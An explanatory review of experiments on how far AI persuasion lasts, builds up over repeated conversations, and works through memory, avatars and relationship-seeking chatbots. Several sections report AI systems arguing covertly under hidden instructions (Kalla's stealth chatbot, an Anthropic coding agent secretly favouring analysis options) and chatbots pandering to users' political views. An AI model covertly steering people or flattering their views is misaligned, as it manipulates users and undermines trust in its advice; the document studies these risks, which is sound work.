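Researchers call an effect statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. With enough participants, even a tiny effect can be significant, so significance doesn't show what share of the original shift remains. AI's effect after ten months was significant, since its interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points excludes zero, but even the top of that interval is only about a quarter of the original 12.9-point shift.

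Reports that AI persuasion lasts for ten months and that 86% of it disappears can therefore both be accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe their one-month result as evidence of durable changes in attitudes. The changes were durable in the sense that the effect was still clearly above zero, but around 60% of it had gone.

An effect may still exist after researchers can no longer detect it. The human persuaders' remaining effect was undetectable after ten months, but the upper end of its interval was 1.9 points, the same as the estimate for AI. In the American election study, the researchers couldn't distinguish the remaining gap between the groups from zero, although their other method showed clear persistence in the same people. Detecting small lasting effects requires very large samples, but both the effects and the samples shrink by follow-up.

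### Donations and one-off decisions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether persuasion lasts when money is at stake. In their fourth experiment, people talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

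About four and a half months later, participants who came back received a new £1 and chose again. Neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. An effect of a few pence is still possible, partly because the control group was small (341 people even at the start). Some people may also have held back because they felt they had already given to the charity once.

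But the fading did not reverse the first donations, which had already been made. The same would be true of a vote cast or a contract signed soon after a conversation. For decisions like these, the effect on the day is what matters, and a follow-up months later can make a well-timed conversation look less harmful than it was. The share of the shift that remains matters more for opinions that people act on repeatedly, or for an attempt to build support gradually, where each new conversation adds to what remains from the earlier ones.

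## Can the effect of many conversations be calculated from one?

The effect of many conversations can't be calculated from one. A single-session experiment with a follow-up measures the size of the immediate effect and the share of it that remains later. To predict the result of eight weekly conversations, researchers also need to know how a conversation affects someone who has already heard the case, which a single session doesn't measure. Depending on what they assume about this, the same two measurements can lead to a prediction of 42, 10 or 6 points after eight weeks.

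### Three answers from the same data

This is illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast. Suppose each weekly conversation adds *e* percentage points to the effect on a person's opinion, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives each week. The effect just after conversation number *n* is then

A(n) = r · A(n−1) + e, starting from A(0) = 0.

If one conversation has an effect *e* of 10 points, and 39% of an effect remains after a month (the middle of the range that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in their British follow-up), then *r*, the share that remains after each week, is about 0.805. This is because a month has about 4.35 weeks, and 0.805 to the power of 4.35 is 0.39. A week after the first conversation, 8.05 points remain, and the second conversation adds 10 more, for a total of 18.05. After eight weekly conversations, the total is about 42 points.

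The total eventually levels off because the amount lost each week grows with it. Growth stops when the weekly loss, (1 − r) × A, equals the *e* points that a new conversation adds. The limit is therefore e/(1 − r) = 10/0.195, or about 51 points.

All of this assumes that the eighth conversation adds as much as the first. If repetition only restores the first effect, the total returns to 10 points after each conversation and falls to about 8 before the next. If each conversation instead adds half as much as the one before (10 points, then 5, then 2.5), the effect peaks at about 13 points and falls to about 6 by week eight, which is less than after the first conversation.

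| What each new conversation does | After 1 | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points | 10 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 51 |
| Restores the effect to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds half as much as the last one | 10 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

An experiment with one conversation and a follow-up would produce the same data in all three cases. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore leave for future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they measured.

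The first row also doesn't account for the limits of the scale. Someone who starts at 60 out of 100 can't gain 42 points. In real data, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose starting opinion was at the 25th percentile but 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agreed had less room to move. Someone who has been through several successful conversations would also have less room to move.

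### The fading rule is uncertain too

The formula assumes that the same proportion of the remaining effect disappears every week. That would leave almost nothing after ten months, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 14% was left.

One way to fit both the 39% and the 14% is to suppose that 1.4 of the 10 points never fade and the other 8.6 fade a little faster than before, so that 39% of the whole still remains after a month. This split rule also gives about 42 points after eight weekly conversations, so a study that measured only that total couldn't distinguish it from the constant rate. If the conversations stop at week eight, the constant rate leaves almost nothing ten months later, while the split rule leaves about 11 points. If they continue for a year, the constant rate gives 51 points and the split rule gives 108, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Neither is a serious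 estimate, because both retained shares are so rough.

Some changes may hardly fade at all. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking with an AI could make people more willing to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the whole effect remained after 14 days (102% retained), whereas a weekly retention rate of 0.805 would leave 65%. The margin of error includes a loss of nearly half, so the result doesn't rule out 65%. But the drop in conspiracy belief also lasted two months almost intact, and a rate near 1 is plausible for beliefs like that. If r = 1, the total given by the formula grows without limit, reaching 80 points after eight conversations.

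Repetition might also change how quickly the effect fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* studied messages that prepare people to resist misleading claims. In one experiment, some people reread the same message about ten days later, which the researchers expected to renew the effect and slow its decay. If persuasive conversations work the same way, *r* rises with each one, and a follow-up to a single conversation underestimates it.

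### Why influence might build up

The best-studied reason to expect effects to accumulate is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a claim as truer when they have encountered it before. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times in one sitting. A week later, they rated how true each statement seemed on a six-point scale. The averages below come from the second experiment, which had 57 participants.

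| Times shown | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first showing of a claim added 0.62 points, and the next eight together added 0.52. The last eighteen added 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. Repetition made claims more believable, but the gains shrank quickly, whereas in the formula they do not. Weekly conversations might have a somewhat larger effect, since Hassan and Barber packed all the showings into about an hour and suspect that spaced repetition works better.

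Repetition may also make less difference to belief in political arguments than in trivia. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and estimated that repetition raises a claim's perceived truth by 0.37 SD on average, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. When people had to judge whether a claim was true on first meeting it, the effect was only 0.10 SD and not clearly above zero. Someone debating immigration with a chatbot is presumably judging its claims from the start. But disagreement alone doesn't prevent the effect, since *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found it among people who accept the science those claims deny. Paraphrases also seem to work about as well as exact repetition, which matters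 because a chatbot rarely words a point the same way twice.

Agreeing to a small request could make someone more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* gives the example of wearing a ribbon in support of blood donation and then volunteering at a donation event. The effect depends on people feeling free to refuse and having no outside reason to agree, and studies have not consistently reproduced it. A token gesture can also leave people less inclined to do more ("slacktivism"). Paid participants have an outside reason to agree, so an experiment might miss a foot-in-the-door effect that occurs when people use a chatbot by choice.

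Trust can also grow. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people tended to trust an AI adviser more after a run of sound explanations and less after a run of bad ones they noticed. In the formula, growing trust would raise *e* from one conversation to the next.

People may also discount an argument because it comes from, say, a lobbyist, but find it more persuasive later, when they remember the argument and have forgotten why they doubted it. Researchers have often struggled to reproduce this sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong initial impact. The growth was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for distrust after the message instead of before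 it.

Those conditions fit a chatbot that reveals its sponsor at the end better than one that introduces itself as a persuader. The effect also requires some initial distrust that can wear off, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-written hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. If people don't discount a chatbot's claims, forgetting the source can't make those claims more persuasive in this way. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that forgetting the source could still strengthen the illusory truth effect over time, but the account based on how easily people process a repeated claim predicts that the effect fades. Ye and colleagues found no consistent trend with delay.

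### Why it might level off or reverse

Saturation is the simplest obstacle, because people can run out of new arguments to hear. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this within single conversations. Their AI models normally made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and shifted opinion by about 14 points. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and shifted opinion by about 10 points. Conversations with three times as many claims therefore had an effect less than 50% larger.

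Across all the conditions in those experiments, the effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling was associated with roughly the same gain, about 2.6 points. Eight conversations, each with new claims, would be three doublings. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far beyond the data, but if it did, the total would be about 22 points before any fading. The formula gives 59 points for the same starting effect, even with fading included. The comparison is rough, partly because the limits also changed the models' speed.

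The effect of boredom is harder to predict. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis of advertising in which attitudes improved over roughly the first ten exposures and then declined. Liking for neutral things, such as unfamiliar images, seems to peak later, at around 62 exposures. But boredom doesn't always protect people. Hassan and Barber suspect that inattention may have strengthened their own result, because people who barely follow a claim are less likely to check it. A bored chatbot user can also close the window, whereas participants in a paid study have a reason to continue.

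People may also resist when they feel pressured, which psychologists call reactance. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who put the claim that microcredits reduced poverty into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition directly increased readers' belief in the claim, but it also made them trust the speaker less and suspect that he was trying to persuade them, and this suspicion lowered their belief. An AI that hides its aim might avoid some of this resistance, although someone who keeps hearing about the same policy will probably become suspicious.

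Competing information works against accumulation between conversations. In the studies pooled by Ye and colleagues, people who received a signal that a repeated claim was false rated it, on average, as less true than claims they had never seen. Feedback and warnings about unreliable sources seemed to work better than simple labels, though few studies tested each kind. In the formula, a friend or a news report that contradicts the chatbot lowers *r*. It may also lower *e* if the person arrives at the next conversation with a good objection. How much contrary information people meet depends on their lives outside the experiment, so a value of *r* that is correct for one country and month might not hold for another.

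### What the chatbot remembers

All of these processes involve changes in the person, but a chatbot with memory also changes, because it uses earlier conversations to tailor later answers. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people, including their goals and beliefs. The study found that ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without an explicit instruction from the user.

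Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested how ChatGPT's memory affects its political answers. From 31 October to 3 November, a browser extension put the same questions to the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale, without being told which answers had used memory.

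With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 SD further towards the user's party. They were at least one point closer to that party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time, so the tilt was small and inconsistent. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote (2 of 576 voting-advice answers), and its sources and tone hardly changed. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

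These results are preliminary, and the audit measured ChatGPT's answers, not whether anyone's opinion changed. The comparison may also understate personalization, because chatbots can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. Still, a chatbot that leans towards what people already think is more likely to reinforce their views than to change them.

Two other audits suggest that chatbots also adapt to users within a conversation, not only through memory. *AI Pandering* had AI-driven personas discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, which moved towards the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found large differences between systems in 7,500 conversations. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every kind of user, Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Google's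 Gemma refused to engage with anyone. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems did not change their position to suit the user. The systems also inferred a user's overall ideology, so they could accommodate the user on subjects the user hadn't yet raised.

An experiment that reported only the average change in opinion could miss this kind of reinforcement. In the Princeton audit, memory moved answers to Democrats 0.11 SD towards the Democratic side and answers to Republicans 0.08 SD towards the Republican side, although the Republican shift on its own could be due to chance. If users' opinions followed the answers, the two groups would move apart while the average hardly changed.

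## What have experiments with weeks of repeated conversation found?

Very few experiments have had people talk with an AI over several weeks. In the largest, Kalla had a chatbot spend eight weeks quietly arguing against people's views on an economic policy, and their attitudes hardly changed. Two smaller studies, one of Italians' convictions and one of Americans' shopping choices, can't isolate the effect of repetition. Hidden influence was much stronger in a one-hour experiment with professional analysts, whose AI agent secretly favored particular ways of doing their work.

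### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom chatbot that argued against each person's existing view of the policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

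| | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a two-answer policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

A single open conversation moved the same kind of people a long way on the same questions. This makes the stealth result much more informative, because its tiny effect could otherwise have meant that nobody was willing to change their mind about this policy, or that the survey questions were too crude to register a change.

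By a rough calculation, the stealth estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.085 SD either way if each group had about 1,050 people, nobody dropped out and the analysis didn't adjust for starting opinions. That gives a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.12 SD. Dropouts would widen the range, and adjusting for starting opinions would narrow it. On these assumptions, the stealth effect can't be distinguished from zero, but the top of the range is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

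Timing may explain part of the gap between the two effects. The open conversation took place at the end, so its effect had little time to fade, while some of the hidden arguments may have been weeks old by then. In the earlier studies of political opinion, between 36% and 57% of an effect remained after about a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, 0.13 to 0.21 SD would remain, still about four to six times the effect of the hidden arguments.

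Courtesy could also have inflated the larger figure, but not the stealth figure if people never noticed the hidden arguments. However, the effect of courtesy would have to be large to explain a tenfold difference.

### How often did people hear an argument?

The stealth chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, and people can use a chatbot for weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone who never heard an argument. The average effect on people who heard one would be 0.034 SD if everyone did, but 0.34 SD if only one in ten did, which is almost as large as the effect of the open conversation.

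So the same average could come from strong persuasion that rarely happened or from weak persuasion that happened all the time. If the topic had come up every week, and each hidden argument had added as much as an open conversation and faded at the rate in the earlier illustration, the total after eight weeks would have been about 1.5 SD. Nothing close to that happened, so people must have heard few arguments, or the arguments were weaker than open ones, or their effects didn't add up.

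Hidden arguments may well be less persuasive than open ones. An openly persuasive chatbot can spend a whole conversation arguing its case, and in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, conversations with more factual claims changed people's views more. A chatbot that is supposed to be helping with a household budget can't make dozens of claims about tax policy without looking odd.

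Whether low exposure is a flaw depends on the research question. To predict what would happen if a company secretly told its popular assistant to oppose a policy, researchers should account for how rarely users raise the topic. If they want to know how persuasive a hidden argument is once a person hears it, they need the effect among users who raised the topic. They could estimate this fairly by comparing those users with users who raised it with the unmodified chatbot. Comparing them with everyone else in the stealth group would be misleading, because people who bring up economic policy probably differ in other ways.

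A chatbot that steered conversations towards its topic would get more chances to argue, but it would also be easier to notice, and people who suspect a motive tend to resist. The experiment tested a chatbot that waited for an opening, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### What the average can hide

A net shift of 1 percentage point could mean that six people in a hundred switched to the intended side and five switched away from it. Similarly, if the attitudes of 2% of people shifted by 1.7 standard deviations (SD) and no one else's changed, the average shift would be 0.034 SD. An average shift that small would hardly matter in an election, but the change would be drastic for the 2% affected.

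Researchers could look for such a group by checking whether opinions became more spread out under the stealth chatbot. But a shift that large in 2% of people would raise the variance (the square of the SD) by only about 6%, and with around 1,050 people per group, chance could easily produce a difference that big. A much larger study, or one that recruited people thought to be vulnerable, would be more likely to find such a group.

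Kalla also tested only one policy, and the immediate effect of open persuasion differs a lot between policies. The chatbot always argued against people's existing views, so the result provides little evidence about a chatbot that leans towards its users' views, as ChatGPT did slightly in the Princeton audit. Testing whether eight weeks of agreement makes people more certain or more extreme would require a chatbot that argued for their existing views.

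The design didn't vary how close people felt to their chatbot, either. The stealth and unmodified groups both had eight weeks to become familiar with it, so the difference between them measures only the effect of the hidden arguments. If eight weeks of ordinary use builds some trust, that trust wasn't enough to give the hidden arguments a large average effect. This is some evidence against a strong version of the relationship theory, but the trust someone builds with a companion chatbot by confiding in it every night could be of a very different kind.

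### Do survey experiments overstate the political risk?

Kalla concludes that they probably do, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. A persuader could try to get around this by hiding arguments in everyday chatbot use, but doing so had very little effect in this experiment.

The conclusion also applies to some of Kalla's own earlier work. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with a total of 19,145 people and found that seven leading models were, overall, more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The new result doesn't contradict this, since a chatbot can be more persuasive than an advertisement in a survey and still reach far fewer people outside it, where people must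 first agree to argue with it. Chen and colleagues had already tried to account for this in their 2025 paper by comparing the cost of persuading large numbers of voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaign methods.

Other researchers have made the same point about reach. David Rand, who helped run the conspiracy-belief study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade people only if they engage with them first, which the article calls a high bar. Simon also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into meaningful real-world influence.

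Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion outside them. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working by now. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because covert persuasion is meant to go unnoticed and nobody could detect a 1-point shift in public opinion without a comparison group. Kalla's experiment had a comparison group and still found little persuasion.

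The inference is strongest for a campaign that has to draw voters into a debate or wait for them to mention its issue. It is weaker when people ask a chatbot for political advice, such as which party has the better economic plan, because they have already raised the subject. An average over eight weeks of everyday use can also miss the effect of a single answer given the night before voting, which needs to last only a day.

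Even a small effect could matter if it reached enough people. If 40% of voters used a chatbot that moved its users by 1 point, the overall shift would be 0.4 points, enough to decide a very close referendum. But the 1-point estimate is uncertain, and it describes a change in people's views on a policy, not in how they vote.

### Four weekly debates in Italy

For the *Talk2AI* project, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected data from Italian adults in spring 2025. Each person had four weekly conversations with the same model on one subject, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral.

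Participants began a session by writing at least 50 words about their position. The conversation then ran for ten messages and ten replies. Afterwards, participants rated on 100-point scales how strongly they still held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also said how they would split a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity related to the topic.

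Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that people's confidence in their initial position stayed fairly stable over the four weeks, despite repeated exposure to AI-generated arguments. They call this "longitudinal inertia in convictions" and interpret it as some anchoring to people's original opinions.

The data fit that interpretation, but also several others. All 770 people in the analysis had all four conversations, so there was no control group to show how convictions would have changed without them. The study randomly assigned each person to a model, which allows comparisons between models but not with people who had no conversations.

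The researchers also didn't tell the models to argue for a position. They added hidden text to the participant's first message, instructing the model to point out any fallacies in the participant's arguments. They later added hidden instructions to keep replies to about 100 words and never let the user change the subject. The model could therefore have criticised the reasoning of both a climate activist and a climate sceptic, and any effects on their opinions might have cancelled out in the average.

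The website encouraged participants to push back by offering ready-made ways to ask for more detail, say why the model was wrong, or question whether it was sure. This kept the debates going for ten rounds, but may also have made people harder to persuade than they would be when chatting for pleasure.

Another problem is that participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the weekly ratings can't show any change that happened during it. If that conversation had lowered someone's conviction by 10 points, and the effect had faded between conversations but each of the next three had only restored it, all four ratings would be the same. Stable ratings are therefore evidence against influence that grows from week to week, but not against a single early shift.

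Self-reported opinion change doesn't solve this, because it shows whether people feel that a conversation influenced them but not the direction of the change. Someone who reports a large change may have become less sure of their view or much more sure. People may also misremember what they thought before, or fail to notice that their view has changed.

These limits matter for the claim in the paper's title that only psychologically susceptible people can be persuaded. Carrillo and colleagues found that people reported more opinion change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, or enjoyed effortful thinking more. Together, the personal and conversational measures predicted about a third of the variation in reported change. But agreeable people may just be more willing to tell researchers that a conversation influenced them. To find out who is actually easier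 to persuade, researchers would need to measure opinions before and after the conversations and include a control group.

The 770 participants were also unusually persistent. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and quality checks removed 44 of those, leaving 29% of the people who registered. (The researchers say they invited 2,545 people, fewer than registered, and do not explain the difference.) People who found the model irritating may have left early, as may those who changed their minds in the first week and saw no reason to continue.

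### Avatars and environmentally friendly shopping

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether an AI with a face and a voice could make people choose greener products. The study randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups spoke with an animated avatar of a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the control group had no conversation.

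All the AI systems had the same facts about packaging and recycling, and participants had to talk for at least five minutes. Before and after the conversation, participants chose one product from each of four pairs on a screen, but they didn't buy anything.

All four avatars increased the choice of sustainable products compared with no conversation, by an estimated 0.40 to 0.61 on the researchers' measure. These differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The avatars beat the text chatbot by almost exactly the same amounts, which implies that it did hardly any better than no conversation. Only the whale avatar clearly improved broader attitudes to the environment.

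About two months later, 287 people (half the original sample) made product choices again. After correction, only the whale group still differed clearly from the control group, with an estimate of 0.66. The corrected p-value of 0.0176 implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than roughly 0.1 to 1.2, so the effect could be quite small or nearly twice the estimate.

The later estimate for the whale is larger than the immediate estimate for any avatar, but this doesn't show that the effect grew. The later group included only people who came back, and some of the products they saw were different. With an average of about 48 people per condition, chance could also explain much of the difference. The whale had the clearest result of the five conditions tested at the follow-up, and the most impressive of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found no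 significant evidence that the whale outperformed the other avatars.

The study also doesn't show how long one conversation's effect lasts, because some people talked with their assigned avatar again in a second session in August 2026, before the final measurement. A technical fault left only 142 people with usable records from that session, including 13 to 21 in each group that talked with an AI. The researchers therefore describe the two-month result as the effect of the whole sequence. They would have had to randomly assign some people to skip the second session to learn whether it added anything.

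The immediate result suggests that presentation can matter a lot. If speech and a visible character can produce an effect where typed text produced almost none, the results of eight weeks with a text chatbot may not predict those of eight weeks with a talking companion. But choosing a refill pouch on a screen is very different from changing a political opinion, and the avatars were openly environmentalist from the start.

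### Professional analysts and a biased assistant

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on choices that people hadn't settled beforehand. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run code for a user, to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative's advisory program was effective and whether the cooperative should expand it.

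The analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to promote that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other one.

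The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Each decision had two options and a coin toss set the agent's preference, so without its influence they would have matched it about 50% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the rate ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity.

Some analysts had stated a preference before they heard the agent's arguments. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. The agent therefore changed existing preferences as well as influencing people who had none. But a preference about how to weight farm data, formed minutes earlier, is much easier to give up than a political opinion.

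Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. About half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, though Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. This is another reason to be careful with Talk2AI, where the main measure of opinion change was people's own account of it.

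The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favored expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the program, versus 36% when it favored the alternative. If each group had about 25 analysts, the margin of error on that 18-point gap is about 27 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers point out that by this stage the analysts had numerical results and a set threshold for success, which left less room for the agent's opinion to affect their choice. Its earlier advice may still have affected the recommendation by changing those results.

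### Why delegated work may be different

The agent raised agreement on a two-option choice 36 points above chance, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted answers to a two-option policy question by 1 point. The studies differ in too many ways for the ratio of these effects to mean much, but some of the differences help explain the gap.

Exposure is the most obvious one. The analysts had to make all four decisions to finish the job, and they had the agent open when they did, so its influence didn't depend on someone mentioning economic policy. They also had a good reason to take its advice, since it was competent and both options were defensible. Deferring to a capable colleague on a close call saves time and may not make the result any worse. The influence is troubling because the analysts didn't know about the agent's preference and so couldn't allow for it.

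The book-choice study by Salvi and colleagues found something similar among 2,012 people, some of whom used a search engine instead of a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the products as sponsored, and persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. Like the analysts, the chatbot users had asked an AI to help them make a decision.

This kind of influence can build up even if the analyst's opinions never change, because an agent with a hidden preference can slant each report in the same direction. The follow-ups in earlier sections measure how much of an effect remains in a person's mind, but here the effect remains in the finished work. If many research teams used agents with the same preference, their results could agree because of that preference and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

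The 86% is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the plan gives less protection than usual. The analysts also chose whether to use the agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 11 of the 61 recruited worked without it. Those 11 may have been the least inclined to follow its advice.

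Those 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used the agent. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The 11 also had less experience on average, so this doesn't prove that the agent improved the work. But it does help explain why the analysts trusted the agent. An agent that prevents obvious mistakes earns a reputation for reliability, which can carry over to questions where its preference came from a coin toss.

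The experiment lasted a single session of about an hour. Over eight weeks, analysts might notice that their agent always favors the same kind of method and start to correct for it, or they might get used to accepting its suggestions and check them less.

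## Does a relationship with a chatbot make people easier to influence?

A month of short daily conversations can make people somewhat more attached to a chatbot, but no sizeable published experiment seems to have tested whether this attachment makes them easier to influence. The common worry is that contact over time produces trust, attachment or dependence, and that people who feel this way become more likely to do what the chatbot asks or believe what it says. Either claim could be true without the other. Someone might be sad to lose a chatbot and still ignore its opinion on taxes. People might also follow a suggestion without feeling any attachment, such as when they install an app a stranger recommended.

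Researchers have mostly studied the two claims separately. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, treats relationship-seeking, deception and persuasion as three distinct capabilities. Separating them makes each one easier to measure, but relational influence depends on how they combine.

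### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which MIT and OpenAI researchers had 981 people talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot version and conversation topic. The chatbot either typed, spoke in a neutral and professional voice, or spoke in a more expressive and responsive one. People either could talk about anything or received a daily prompt, which was personal for some (such as what they felt most grateful for) and impersonal for others (such as how historical events shaped technology).

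The outcome closest to attachment was emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. The average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. By the end of the month, people who used the neutral voice (a coefficient of −0.07) or the expressive voice (−0.11) were slightly less dependent than those who typed. People given personal prompts were also slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics (−0.06). These differences go against the expectation that a warmer voice and more intimate subjects create stronger bonds.

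But these estimates adjust for the time people spent with the chatbot, which is questionable here. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. If an expressive voice makes people dependent partly by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes that part of the effect. The apparent benefits of voice also shrank among heavier users.

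People who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people talked beyond the daily minimum, so dependence might have led to longer conversations, or a bad month might have caused both. Average use stayed close to 5.3 minutes a day throughout, so the typical participant did little more than the study required and showed no sign of being drawn into longer use.

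The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely. It can't show how much dependence formed in the first week either, because Fang and colleagues took the starting measurement after that week. The chatbot never argued for a position or asked for a favour, so the trial doesn't test whether dependent users are easier to influence.

### A chatbot designed to seek a relationship

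Stronger evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with users. They did this by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal activity of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, or subtracting it. Adding the vector made the model warmer, funnier and more inclined to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Users couldn't talk the model out of its assigned manner as easily as they could have if a written instruction had set it.

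In the main trial, 1,996 UK adults had at least one conversation with one of five versions of a chatbot, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. They talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% completed the final session. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

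People who talked with a relationship-seeking model were 6.0 points sadder on a 0-to-100 scale when the week's conversations ended. The table lists other effects on similar scales.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking vs. relationship-avoiding | Emotional vs. political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
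| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

These effects are good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment, but it's less clear how much the length of the relationship added. Sadness at the end of each week grew over the month, and grew faster with relationship-seeking models, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The tendency to see the AI as a friend was present after a week and then stayed about the same. People felt less connected and understood as the month went on. They rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth.

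So the bond doesn't simply deepen with every conversation or with a warmer chatbot. The moderately relationship-seeking model produced more attachment than the most intense one. Similarly, people in the US sample of *CompanionSim* (2026) rated chatbots that displayed companion-like behaviour as slightly less likeable and less trustworthy than others. Chatbots' claims about having a relationship with the user consistently contributed to these lower ratings.

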